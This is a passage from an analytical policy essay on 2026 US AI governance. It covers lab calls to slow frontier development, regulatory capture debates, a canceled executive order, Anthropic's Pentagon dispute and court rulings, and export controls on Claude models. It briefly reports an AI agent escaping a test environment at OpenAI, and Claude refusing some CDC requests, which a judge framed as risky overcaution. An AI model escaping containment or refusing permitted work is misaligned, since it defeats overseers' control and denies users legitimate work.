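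Altman agreed within hours, and Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the general direction (VandeHei and Allen, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). Zuckerberg did not, saying that each lab already had the "responsibility and incentive" to train its models at a safe pace (ABC News, *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House*, 2026).

Trump opposed the slowdown. Superville and Tang reported that the day after Amodei's essay, he conceded that "we can put guardrails" but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". He soon called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX", and then told the United Nations that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI. House Speaker Johnson ruled out a moratorium because "we will lose our edge to China", according to ABC News.

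The labs asked again on November 30. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the labs, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and control over the overall pace of AI. VandeHei and Allen explain that the speed limit would make a lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block training or releases. Amodei still opposed stopping AI development, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

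Anthropic also announced that it would itself try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, and that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling that delay "very substantial" when American labs are "rarely more than a few months apart". The 14 days are between a sixth and a quarter of the wait he wants the law to impose on everyone. That difference roughly indicates how much more caution a lab will accept if its rivals have to accept it too.

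On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. A lab would have to show enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. To measure progress, they suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Without those details, the proposal would give a cautious lab little protection from a reckless one.

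By early December there were still no new laws. Sacks had dismissed Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, while Hassabis had endorsed a British call for a global agreement on human control of AI.

### Whether the president or the money drives the race

One explanation for why access failed is that Trump would not provide what the labs needed from him. Anthropic can delay its own model without his help, but it can't make Meta do the same. Companies that agree to limit what they produce can break antitrust law, and Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. A president could ask Congress for an antitrust exemption or for rules that bind every lab.

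But the labs had strong reasons to race that had nothing to do with Trump. According to Basu, OpenAI presented a range of new AI products on the day its president signed the Accord, and it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. In its leaked prospectus for selling shares to the public, Anthropic described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company went public in November. Investors who pay such prices expect growth, and they would still expect it if the chief executives lost their access to Trump.

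In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes a related criticism of Anthropic's strategy. Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top", in which a successful lab's safety practices put pressure on others to copy them, and he admits that this works better for a lab in the lead. Mowshowitz replies that by racing toward superintelligence, Anthropic also pushes its rivals to build it faster. If he is right, a lab that joins the race helps accelerate it, even if the lab sincerely wants everyone to slow down.

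The calls for a slowdown may have had commercial motives too. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that spending billions on a race for the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. A lab that wanted to spend less on the race would welcome a rule that made its competitors spend less too. Employees also applied pressure, since many at OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly believed their strongest unreleased models were no longer safe to release.

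Still, the calls were more than talk, since both Anthropic and OpenAI slowed themselves down without needing a president's permission. Anthropic's six-week delay lost it time against its rivals. Constantin reported that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a test environment, and that it described this as having "a real competitive cost".

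The 2026 record therefore supports the first premise much better than the second. Trump wanted a national lead, but he still had Amodei to dinner after the call for a slowdown. The Accord is the best recent evidence that access helped entrench the race, because Zuckerberg, who opposed a collective slowdown, used his access to offer the president another way to respond to public alarm. But Trump had rejected the slowdown before Zuckerberg pitched the Accord, so he might well have done so even if he had never spoken to any chief executive.

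Private money looks like the main cause of the race among American labs. Trump made the race harder to stop by refusing to coordinate a slowdown, and faster permits and cheaper power may have sped it up. But there is little sign that the labs were competing mainly for his favor.

### Chips for China

Access helped Nvidia sell advanced chips to China, so it does not simply reward companies for extending America's lead. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a license to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump in July, and within days the company announced that the government had promised to grant the licenses. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales. Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20 percent and that Huang had bargained him down.

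In December 2025, days after another meeting with Huang, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the much more powerful H200, but not its newest chips, to approved customers in China, with the US government taking a 25 percent cut. Beijing had meanwhile discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, so Nvidia could not count on sales even with permission.

Supporters of the sales, including Sacks, argued that selling the chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take business from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor. On this view, the sales protect America's lead in chips even if they narrow its lead in models. But the sales are hard to reconcile with a race that has no second place, because the chips help Chinese labs train and run the models that American labs are supposed to beat. Trump seems to have been willing to trade some of the lead for revenue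 and better relations with Beijing.

Huang's success weakens the premise that labs win favor by promising a national lead, but it doesn't show that access slows the race. Nvidia sells to the competitors, so it profits when more of them compete and when each buys more. A closer Chinese rival would also make it harder for American labs to justify a delay. Amodei wants Washington to keep its export controls and, Mowshowitz notes, supports three bills intended to restrain China. If Chinese labs had fewer chips, American labs could spend more time on safety without falling behind. Huang and Amodei use their access to push for opposing policies, and Huang has had more success on chips.

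### The incident channel

Trump's agreement with Xi in September 2026 also fits poorly with the view that he cared only about winning. During Xi's state visit, the two governments agreed to hold talks about the risks and benefits of AI, with a round scheduled for November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *Urgent* (2026), by China's state news agency Xinhua, and Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) report the same terms. Before the summit, economic officials had discussed giving each other early warnings of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

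Countries can race and still want a channel for explaining accidents to each other. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, everyone gets a payoff of 0 in a disaster, whoever causes it. If an American AI agent broke into Chinese hospitals, for example, a quick explanation could keep Beijing from mistaking the accident for an attack. But neither country has to train its models more slowly to use the channel, so it could reduce the harm from an accident without reducing the pressure to cut corners.

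The channel is also weak evidence for what company leaders can achieve through access. Altman, Huang and Zuckerberg attended the state dinner for Xi, but officials had been discussing early warnings before the dinner. Amodei applauded the channel, which fits the third step of his plan, but there is no public evidence that he or any other chief executive persuaded Trump to accept it. Trump sounded reluctant a few days later, telling reporters, "I didn’t want to do anything, because we’re leading," as quoted by Rugaber and colleagues.

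## The view that access captures the regulator

Company leaders can also use their access to weaken or block rules meant to protect the public, which would shrink *L* in the inequality. But Sacks accuses labs that call for strict rules of wanting to burden competitors who can't afford to comply. Scholars have studied both kinds of regulatory capture for decades.

### Stigler's theory and a stricter test

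The economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the classic account, argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Companies want to use the government's power to force people to do things, which no company has. Stigler listed four favors they seek: cash subsidies, limits on new competitors, measures that hold back substitutes for their products or promote complements, and fixed prices. He expected an industry to prefer limits on competitors to cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who claim a share of it.

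His main example was trucking. By the early 1930s trucks were taking short-distance freight from the railroads, and every state limited their size and weight. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the country, weight limits tended to be looser in states where the average rail journey was long and trucks threatened the railroads less.

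Stigler inferred the purpose of a rule from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that almost any rule benefits somebody, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. They want three things from a person who alleges capture:

1. An account of the public interest that evidence or argument could refute.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's.
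3. Intent and action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Their definition also requires the shift to happen "consistently or repeatedly", a strict requirement that they admit will miss some real cases.

Carpenter and Moss also broaden Stigler's theory, which mostly concerned rules that keep new competitors out. They call this entry-barrier capture and add corrosive capture, in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced. They suspect that companies find corrosive capture easier to organize, since lighter rules save money for the whole industry, while a barrier helps some firms and hurts others. Capture of either kind can be weak, so that the public still gains something from the rule, or strong enough that the public would be better off scrapping the rule or starting again.

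### What experts on AI policy feared

Wei, Ezell and colleagues applied these ideas to AI in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and other nonprofits. None of the interviewees worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The table lists the channels of influence the interviewees named most often.

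| Channel | How it works | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer officials toward certain problems and solutions | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies lobby officials at meetings, dinners and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies fund researchers, whose work then influences policy | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold facts or release only flattering ones | 9 |
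| Status | Officials defer to executives' expertise or prestige | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies influence the press, which then influences officials | 7 |

Experts in only four interviews identified donations and gifts as important. The counts show how many experts mentioned a channel, not how well it works. Most of the experts did not think that US policy had been captured.

Most feared weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI rules to limit competition, and two of them doubted it was happening. One said labs had no market position to protect because their products were not yet a commercial success. That reason no longer holds, since Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August 2026. The other said legal barriers made no sense when training a model already cost a billion dollars, which keeps out most newcomers.

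As an example of agenda-setting, the experts described companies telling officials that regulation would make America lose its race with China. Two years later, Trump heard the same argument hours before he was due to sign an order on AI.

### The order Trump canceled

The order was a response to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company gave it only to selected partners. Officials spent weeks negotiating the text and briefed the leading labs on it. Anthropic and OpenAI indicated their support, according to Kahn. Other companies may have been less supportive. Pigman (2026), in *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, relays reports that tech companies wanted to cut the government's period of early access from 90 days to 14.

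Under the draft, a developer could ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model", a label that the National Security Agency (NSA) would assign using a classified test of hacking ability. The developer could then give the government access for up to 90 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that the order would put off the question of what to do if officials found a model dangerous.

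On Wednesday, May 20, 2026, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the signing of an order the next afternoon. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as White House AI and crypto czar in March, called Trump on Thursday morning without telling the president's staff. He warned that voluntary review could become a licensing system, slow American developers and give China the lead. The White House canceled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in the air. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead.

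Sacks's call surprised officials because he had attended briefings on the order that week and reportedly said he wouldn't oppose it. Accounts differ on the timing. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reports that he approached Trump on Wednesday night.

Elon Musk's and Mark Zuckerberg's roles are less certain. Semafor reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that both had helped persuade the White House to drop the order, with support from officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Musk called a similar report in The Washington Post false. "I still don't know what was in that executive order," he wrote, adding that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta said Zuckerberg had also spoken with the president only after that decision.

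Other explanations don't involve lobbying. Gizmodo mentions reports that several chief executives could not attend and planned to send subordinates, which would have spoiled the photograph. One source told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation".

Trump signed a new version of the order on June 2 without a ceremony. O'Brien reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed it. The signed text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), matches the leaked draft almost word for word.

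| Provision | May draft | June 2 order |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before release to other trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Participation by developers | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Mandatory licensing | Expressly not authorized | Expressly not authorized, in the same words |
| Who decides which models are covered | Director of the NSA | Director of the NSA |
| Role of the Commerce Department | Agencies consult the head of its standards institute | Agencies consult the Commerce Secretary, through the head of the institute |
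| What happens if a model is dangerous | Not stated | Not stated |

The draft had already ruled out licensing, so the new version did nothing more to ease Sacks's fear of it. That fear had some basis. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) told clients that the voluntary framework could become a foundation for heavier federal oversight. But the only change in the new version that mattered to a lab was the shorter wait.

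### Whether the cancellation was capture

It is hard to say which version served the public better. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket that statutes can serve as a measure of the public interest, but Congress has passed no law on reviewing frontier models. Opinion polls are another possible measure. In a survey of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, 79 percent wanted the government to test models before release and 87 percent wanted it to be able to block dangerous ones. Neither version of the order went that far, and the survey can't show that 90 days is better than 30.

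A longer review gives officials more time to find flaws and warn hospitals and banks. But a lab that takes part releases its model later than one that doesn't. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the draft, also doubted that the government had enough staff to review every model for that long. In the starting case of the inequality, one month of testing saves the lab 24 and costs it 20. If three months cost 60, the second and third months would together have to save more than 36 to make the wait worthwhile. A lab that expected less would decline, and a 30-day review that every lab accepts could well protect people better than a 90-day review that most labs skip.

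Policy did shift toward what some companies wanted, but it is harder to tell whether it did so repeatedly. In December 2025 Trump signed an order aimed at curbing state AI laws, a week after Jensen Huang of Nvidia urged lawmakers to oppose state regulation. Carpenter and Moss describe overriding state rules as a favorite method of deregulation under President George W. Bush, so the order fits the pattern of corrosive capture. But the timing is weak evidence that Huang caused it.

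The case is weakest on what caused the May cancellation. Sacks clearly meant to stop the order, and one official said he "derailed it". But he runs an investment firm, not a lab, and the two lab leaders named in the reports both deny calling beforehand. The reported request for 14 days is better evidence because it concerns the one important provision that changed, though nobody has said publicly which companies made it. Trump may also have needed little persuading, since he had scrapped President Biden's order on AI safety on his first day back in office.

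OpenAI and Anthropic's support for the draft doesn't rule out capture, because under Carpenter and Moss's definition, part of an industry can capture a regulator. It does mean that the industry as a whole did not capture anything. The two labs had the models with the strongest hacking abilities at the time, so the review would have applied to them first. They were also giving up little, since both already let a federal testing center examine their models.

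The episode is therefore a plausible but unproven case of weak corrosive capture. It probably had little effect on *L*, because neither version made labs liable for accidents or let officials stop a release. The main loss to safety was up to 60 days in which outsiders could have found a problem.

### The charge that strict rules are the capture

Sacks had been accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture long before he called Trump. In October 2025 he wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "frenzy" of state rules that hurt startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing".

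The economics behind Sacks's accusation is sound. A lawyer, an audit or a safety report costs a small company about as much as a large one, but the large company can spread the cost over far more sales. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) describes how the economist Sam Peltzman applies this point to rules that do protect people. Drug testing requirements favor established drug makers, and the banking reforms of 2010 drove many smaller banks out of business.

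The Fortune opinion article *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) cites an estimate by Harvard Kennedy School researchers that a 200 percent rise in fixed compliance costs would cut a startup's operating margin from 13 percent to minus 7 percent. This implies that compliance initially took about 10 percent of the startup's revenue. For a company with the same compliance costs and 100 times the revenue, the increase would take only 0.2 percent of revenue.

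In October 2026, Sacks attacked a safety bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as a frontier model. The leading models take roughly 100 times as many, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks conceded that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but predicted that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. His prediction is believable because a fixed threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper.

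*David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Amodei replied to the general charge in August by saying that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has backed exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or cover only the most capable models. Kahn adds that safety rules rarely destroy competition, giving the example of San Francisco, which regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000.

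Some historical evidence also supports Amodei. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator, partly because interest groups might capture it, but notes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades.

Exemptions for small companies don't address every version of the charge, though. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei called for a slowdown. A rule that slows all the leading labs could preserve Anthropic's lead over OpenAI or Google even if it exempts every startup. Karpf supports regulation but doesn't want the labs to design it, and Noah (2026) takes a similar position in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*.

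### How to tell the two kinds apart

Both kinds of capture can occur in one industry, and even in one agency. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railroad president, advising him not to seek the repeal of the law that created the new railroad commission. Olney thought the commission could satisfy the public's demand for supervision while that supervision stayed "almost entirely nominal". Carpenter and Moss caution that the letter proves only what Olney expected. But an AI regulator could be captured in both ways at once, with paperwork that deters startups and inspections that place no burden on the big labs.

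Offering Anthropic a narrower rule would be a good way to test Sacks's accusation. If Congress raised the bill's threshold to cover only the largest models, or let it rise as the leading models grow, the startups would be exempt and the leading labs would still have to comply. Anthropic would have no reason to object if it cared only about the most dangerous models. If it insisted on the lower threshold, it would need a safety reason, such as that developers keep building more capable models with the same amount of computing.

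The best evidence of corrosive capture is the difference between what companies say in public and what they ask for in private. Wei and colleagues cite reports that many companies that publicly support AI regulation are much less supportive in private. Drafts, emails and call logs could show this difference and also settle whether Musk and Zuckerberg called Trump before he canceled the signing.

It also matters whether opponents of a rule propose another way to make labs pay for harm. Sacks wants product liability, rather than an approval regime, to discipline AI companies, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Strict liability would raise *L*, so a serious campaign for it would be hard to describe as corrosive capture. But courts act after the harm is done, and they can't collect more than a lab is worth, which might be far less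 than the damage from a catastrophe.

According to MRC Free Speech America (2026), Sacks said Anthropic might be acting from ideology rather than to shut out competitors, but called the result capture "regardless". He is wrong by Carpenter and Moss's definition, under which a rule that happens to help its supporters is capture only if they intended to turn it against the public interest.

The two kinds of capture could also have opposite effects on safety. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams are more cautious when there are fewer of them. Rules that keep out newcomers could therefore harm customers but still make a disaster less likely, at least until the protected labs used their political power to weaken the rules for themselves. Corrosive capture, in which labs escape rules, has no such benefit, so it is the greater concern for anyone worried mainly about accidents.

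### Advisory posts and donations

Sacks is hard to classify as either industry or government. He stopped being czar in March 2026, but he co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, and CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) still called him a top Trump adviser on AI that September. *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026), from the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, says his financial disclosure listed 449 AI investments. His firm, Craft Ventures, invests in AI startups, which he says strict rules would hurt. He may well believe this, but he also stands to gain if Trump accepts his argument.

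Council members, nearly all of them technology executives or investors, can advise the president without registering as lobbyists or waiting for an invitation. Some also have direct access outside the council. Huang has said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told him to call whenever he needed the president, and that officials have been available "every single time". There is no public evidence that the council itself has weakened a safety rule, and Sacks stopped the May order with a phone call rather than a council report.

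Several members have also given large sums to political causes. In 2025 the investor Marc Andreessen gave $12.5 million to Leading the Future, a fund that promotes the AI industry's interests in elections, and $11.9 million to a similar fund for cryptocurrency. Sergey Brin of Google gave the Republican National Committee more than $400,000 that May. By May 2026 he had also given millions to Steve Hilton, whom Trump has endorsed for governor of California. Google and Nvidia each gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and Huang contributed to the new White House ballroom.

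Nvidia's $1 million gift is one five-millionth of the $5 trillion at which investors have valued the company, so the size of the gift is little evidence of what Nvidia expected in return. Spending on elections may have more influence, because it can frighten legislators before anyone writes a bill. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that when Andreessen's firm announced in 2023 that it would back candidates who shared its views on technology, many elected officials understood this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. Andreessen's gifts are therefore better evidence of pressure on Congress than of influence over Trump.

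### Policy by phone call

Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that Trump's cancellation of the May order had drawbacks even for its opponents. Without a formal process, the government would still seek access to powerful models, but through private channels and on terms that changed from case to case. Large companies might put off using new models if they couldn't tell whether anyone had checked them. If a model caused a serious cyberattack, the White House would have to improvise under pressure and would probably overreact.

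There was already some evidence of uneven treatment. In May, Kahn wrote that the White House had stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies, but had not scrutinized OpenAI's comparable model, GPT-5.5, in the same way. OpenAI also seems to have had more freedom in state politics. Semafor reported that the White House had allowed the company to push for state AI rules, despite Trump's order threatening states that passed unwelcome ones.

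Events in June supported only part of the argument. Later that month, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic, the kind of sudden intervention that Frazier and Rozenshtein had feared. But Trump had already signed the order by then, so a written voluntary process was not enough to prevent it. The two had also warned that only Congress could provide stability while the president's policy depended on whom he had spoken to last.

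This unpredictability weakens a lab's incentive to prepare for government review. A lab that hires testers and sets aside 30 days before each release gains little if a rival can get the requirement dropped, or if officials can restrict the lab's model anyway. Spending the same money on people who can reach the president may protect the lab more.

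## The view that access puts the lab under the state's control

A government can make a lab less careful by exploiting its fear of losing the leader's favor. If a lab refuses to let the army use its model for something the lab considers unsafe, the government can cancel the lab's contracts, frighten off its customers and buy from a rival with fewer restrictions. Other labs may then drop their own restrictions before anyone asks them to, because *g* in the inequality becomes negative for all of them even though the government has punished only one. In the starting case the lab's margin was only 4, so any expected penalty larger than that would make it stop being careful.

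The case for state control is just as strong. Voters can remove a government that spies on them or fights badly, but not the management of a software company. If a supplier's contract forbids something the law allows, the supplier has made military policy. A company that rules out surveillance this year could rule out helping an unpopular ally next year. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank aligned with Trump, argued that a company may decline the government's business but can't expect to become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

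The state may also be the only body that can enforce caution. If a lab decides to release a dangerous model, its rivals can't stop it, and its customers may not know about the danger until the model harms them. Anthropic itself has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* points out. In 2026 the US government used its power over labs both to remove restrictions and to impose them.

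### Anthropic's two refusals

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, on looser terms than other customers, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The government could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

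These bans were only written terms. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of stopping a banned use. The Pentagon did not object to the bans at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it added the two-year contract worth up to $200 million, one of the four it awarded to labs that month.

The dispute began that fall, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo that included the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" and required an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

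Anthropic had a different reason for each ban. It thought Claude was too unreliable to run lethal weapons by itself, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address". For example, an agency might lawfully hold millions of scattered records, too many for its staff to read, and an AI system could turn them into a profile of every citizen. This weakens the argument about a private veto, because a promise to obey the law doesn't protect people from uses the law doesn't cover. But an elected Congress can update the law, and Anthropic's critics can fairly ask why a company should set limits before Congress does.

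The best evidence that Anthropic wanted a veto came from Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. Michael said that on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a ban. An officer who had to phone a company during an attack would face a private veto. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

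On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He said that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. Then he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which bars a company's products from defense work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the bans. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

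Amodei publicly refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then ordered that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". On its face, this barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military. The formal designation came on March 3.

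Hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the military. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which sounds more like a technical safeguard than a contractual ban. Amodei called it "safety theater" in a message to his employees, but this is weak evidence because he was writing about a competitor on the day he lost the business. Anthropic had no way to enforce its bans, so a technical safeguard could restrict the Pentagon more than they had, depending on who could switch it off. The timing also suggests that OpenAI had been negotiating before Trump's announcement, so the punishment probably wasn't its main reason for signing.

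### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two separate laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It lost one case and won the other.

| | Designation under the 2010 law | Designation under the 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco (Judge Lin) | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (Judges Katsas, Rao and Henderson) |
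| First ruling | March 26: Lin blocked it | April 8: the judges left it in force |
| Main ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, by 2 to 1 |

The case before Lin also covered Trump's ban on federal use and Hegseth's order to military contractors, and Lin found both unlawful. Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and had violated the company's right to due process by giving it no notice of the accusations and no chance to answer them.

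Much of Lin's reasoning concerned a four-page memo by Michael, the only risk analysis behind the designation. Michael wrote it one business day after Hegseth announced the result, while still negotiating with Anthropic. The memo partly blamed the increased risk on the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "we are very close here". Lin concluded that officials would not have sought a deal with a company they truly suspected of sabotage.

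The memo's main concern was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic's uncontradicted evidence showed that it can't reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version, but conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model, whose inner workings nobody fully understands. The government's only remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic.

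Lin held that distrust was not enough under the 2010 law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin took this to mean covert acts, not open disagreement over a contract. Hegseth had also skipped required steps, such as explaining to Congress why milder measures wouldn't work. The government admitted that no law let him bar contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin did not order the Pentagon to keep using Claude, and had already observed in March that if it had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude", according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

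The D.C. Circuit deferred much more to the Pentagon. In April, the judges declined to suspend the second designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, the majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job. He warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim.

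Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" and said she saw no evidence of malice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Katsas's worry is that training alone can make a model refuse an order, which is different from the fear of remote sabotage that the government had dropped in Lin's court. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. But the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it on a fix. The Pentagon uses a version built for national security and tests each new model on realistic tasks before deploying it. Unexpected refusals would still be a good reason to buy another company's model, but they are a weaker reason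 to declare Anthropic a security risk, which also stops other defense contractors from using it as a subcontractor.

Neither case is over. On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case there, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was likely to appeal Lin's decision in the other case. Until a higher court acts, the Pentagon can exclude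 Claude, but Trump's wider ban and the order to contractors have no force.

Congress could settle part of the question. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that a defense bill under discussion in July would bar the government from designating an American company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. If the bill passed, a lab could still lose a sale by being cautious, but the government could not penalize it with this designation.

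### The models that disappeared in June

In June 2026 the administration intervened to make labs more cautious. Ten days after Trump signed the order on voluntary testing, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two strongest models, Claude Fable 5, which was open to the public, and Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the measure a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable. Anthropic took both models down on June 12 and restored them on July 1.

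Export controls usually stop a product from leaving the country. Here the government seems to have relied on the idea of a "deemed export", under which giving controlled technology to a foreigner counts as exporting it, even within the United States. Anthropic would probably have had to check every user's nationality to keep the models running for Americans.

An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog explains why the law was a poor fit. A foreigner with an account has only potential access to answers the model hasn't written yet, and the Commerce Department's export bureau has said that potential access doesn't count as a release. The government could instead have put the models on its list of controlled items. But the category for model weights was part of a Biden-era rule. Trump's Commerce Department had rescinded that rule in May 2025, when the administration wanted fewer AI rules, so the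 administration had no suitable rule when it decided to stop a model.

People disagree about why the government acted. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) attributes the takedown to security fears, and Amazon had raised concerns about safety at Anthropic with the Treasury secretary. Transformer published the suspicion that the government wasn't seriously worried about the model and wanted to hurt a company it had been feuding with for months.

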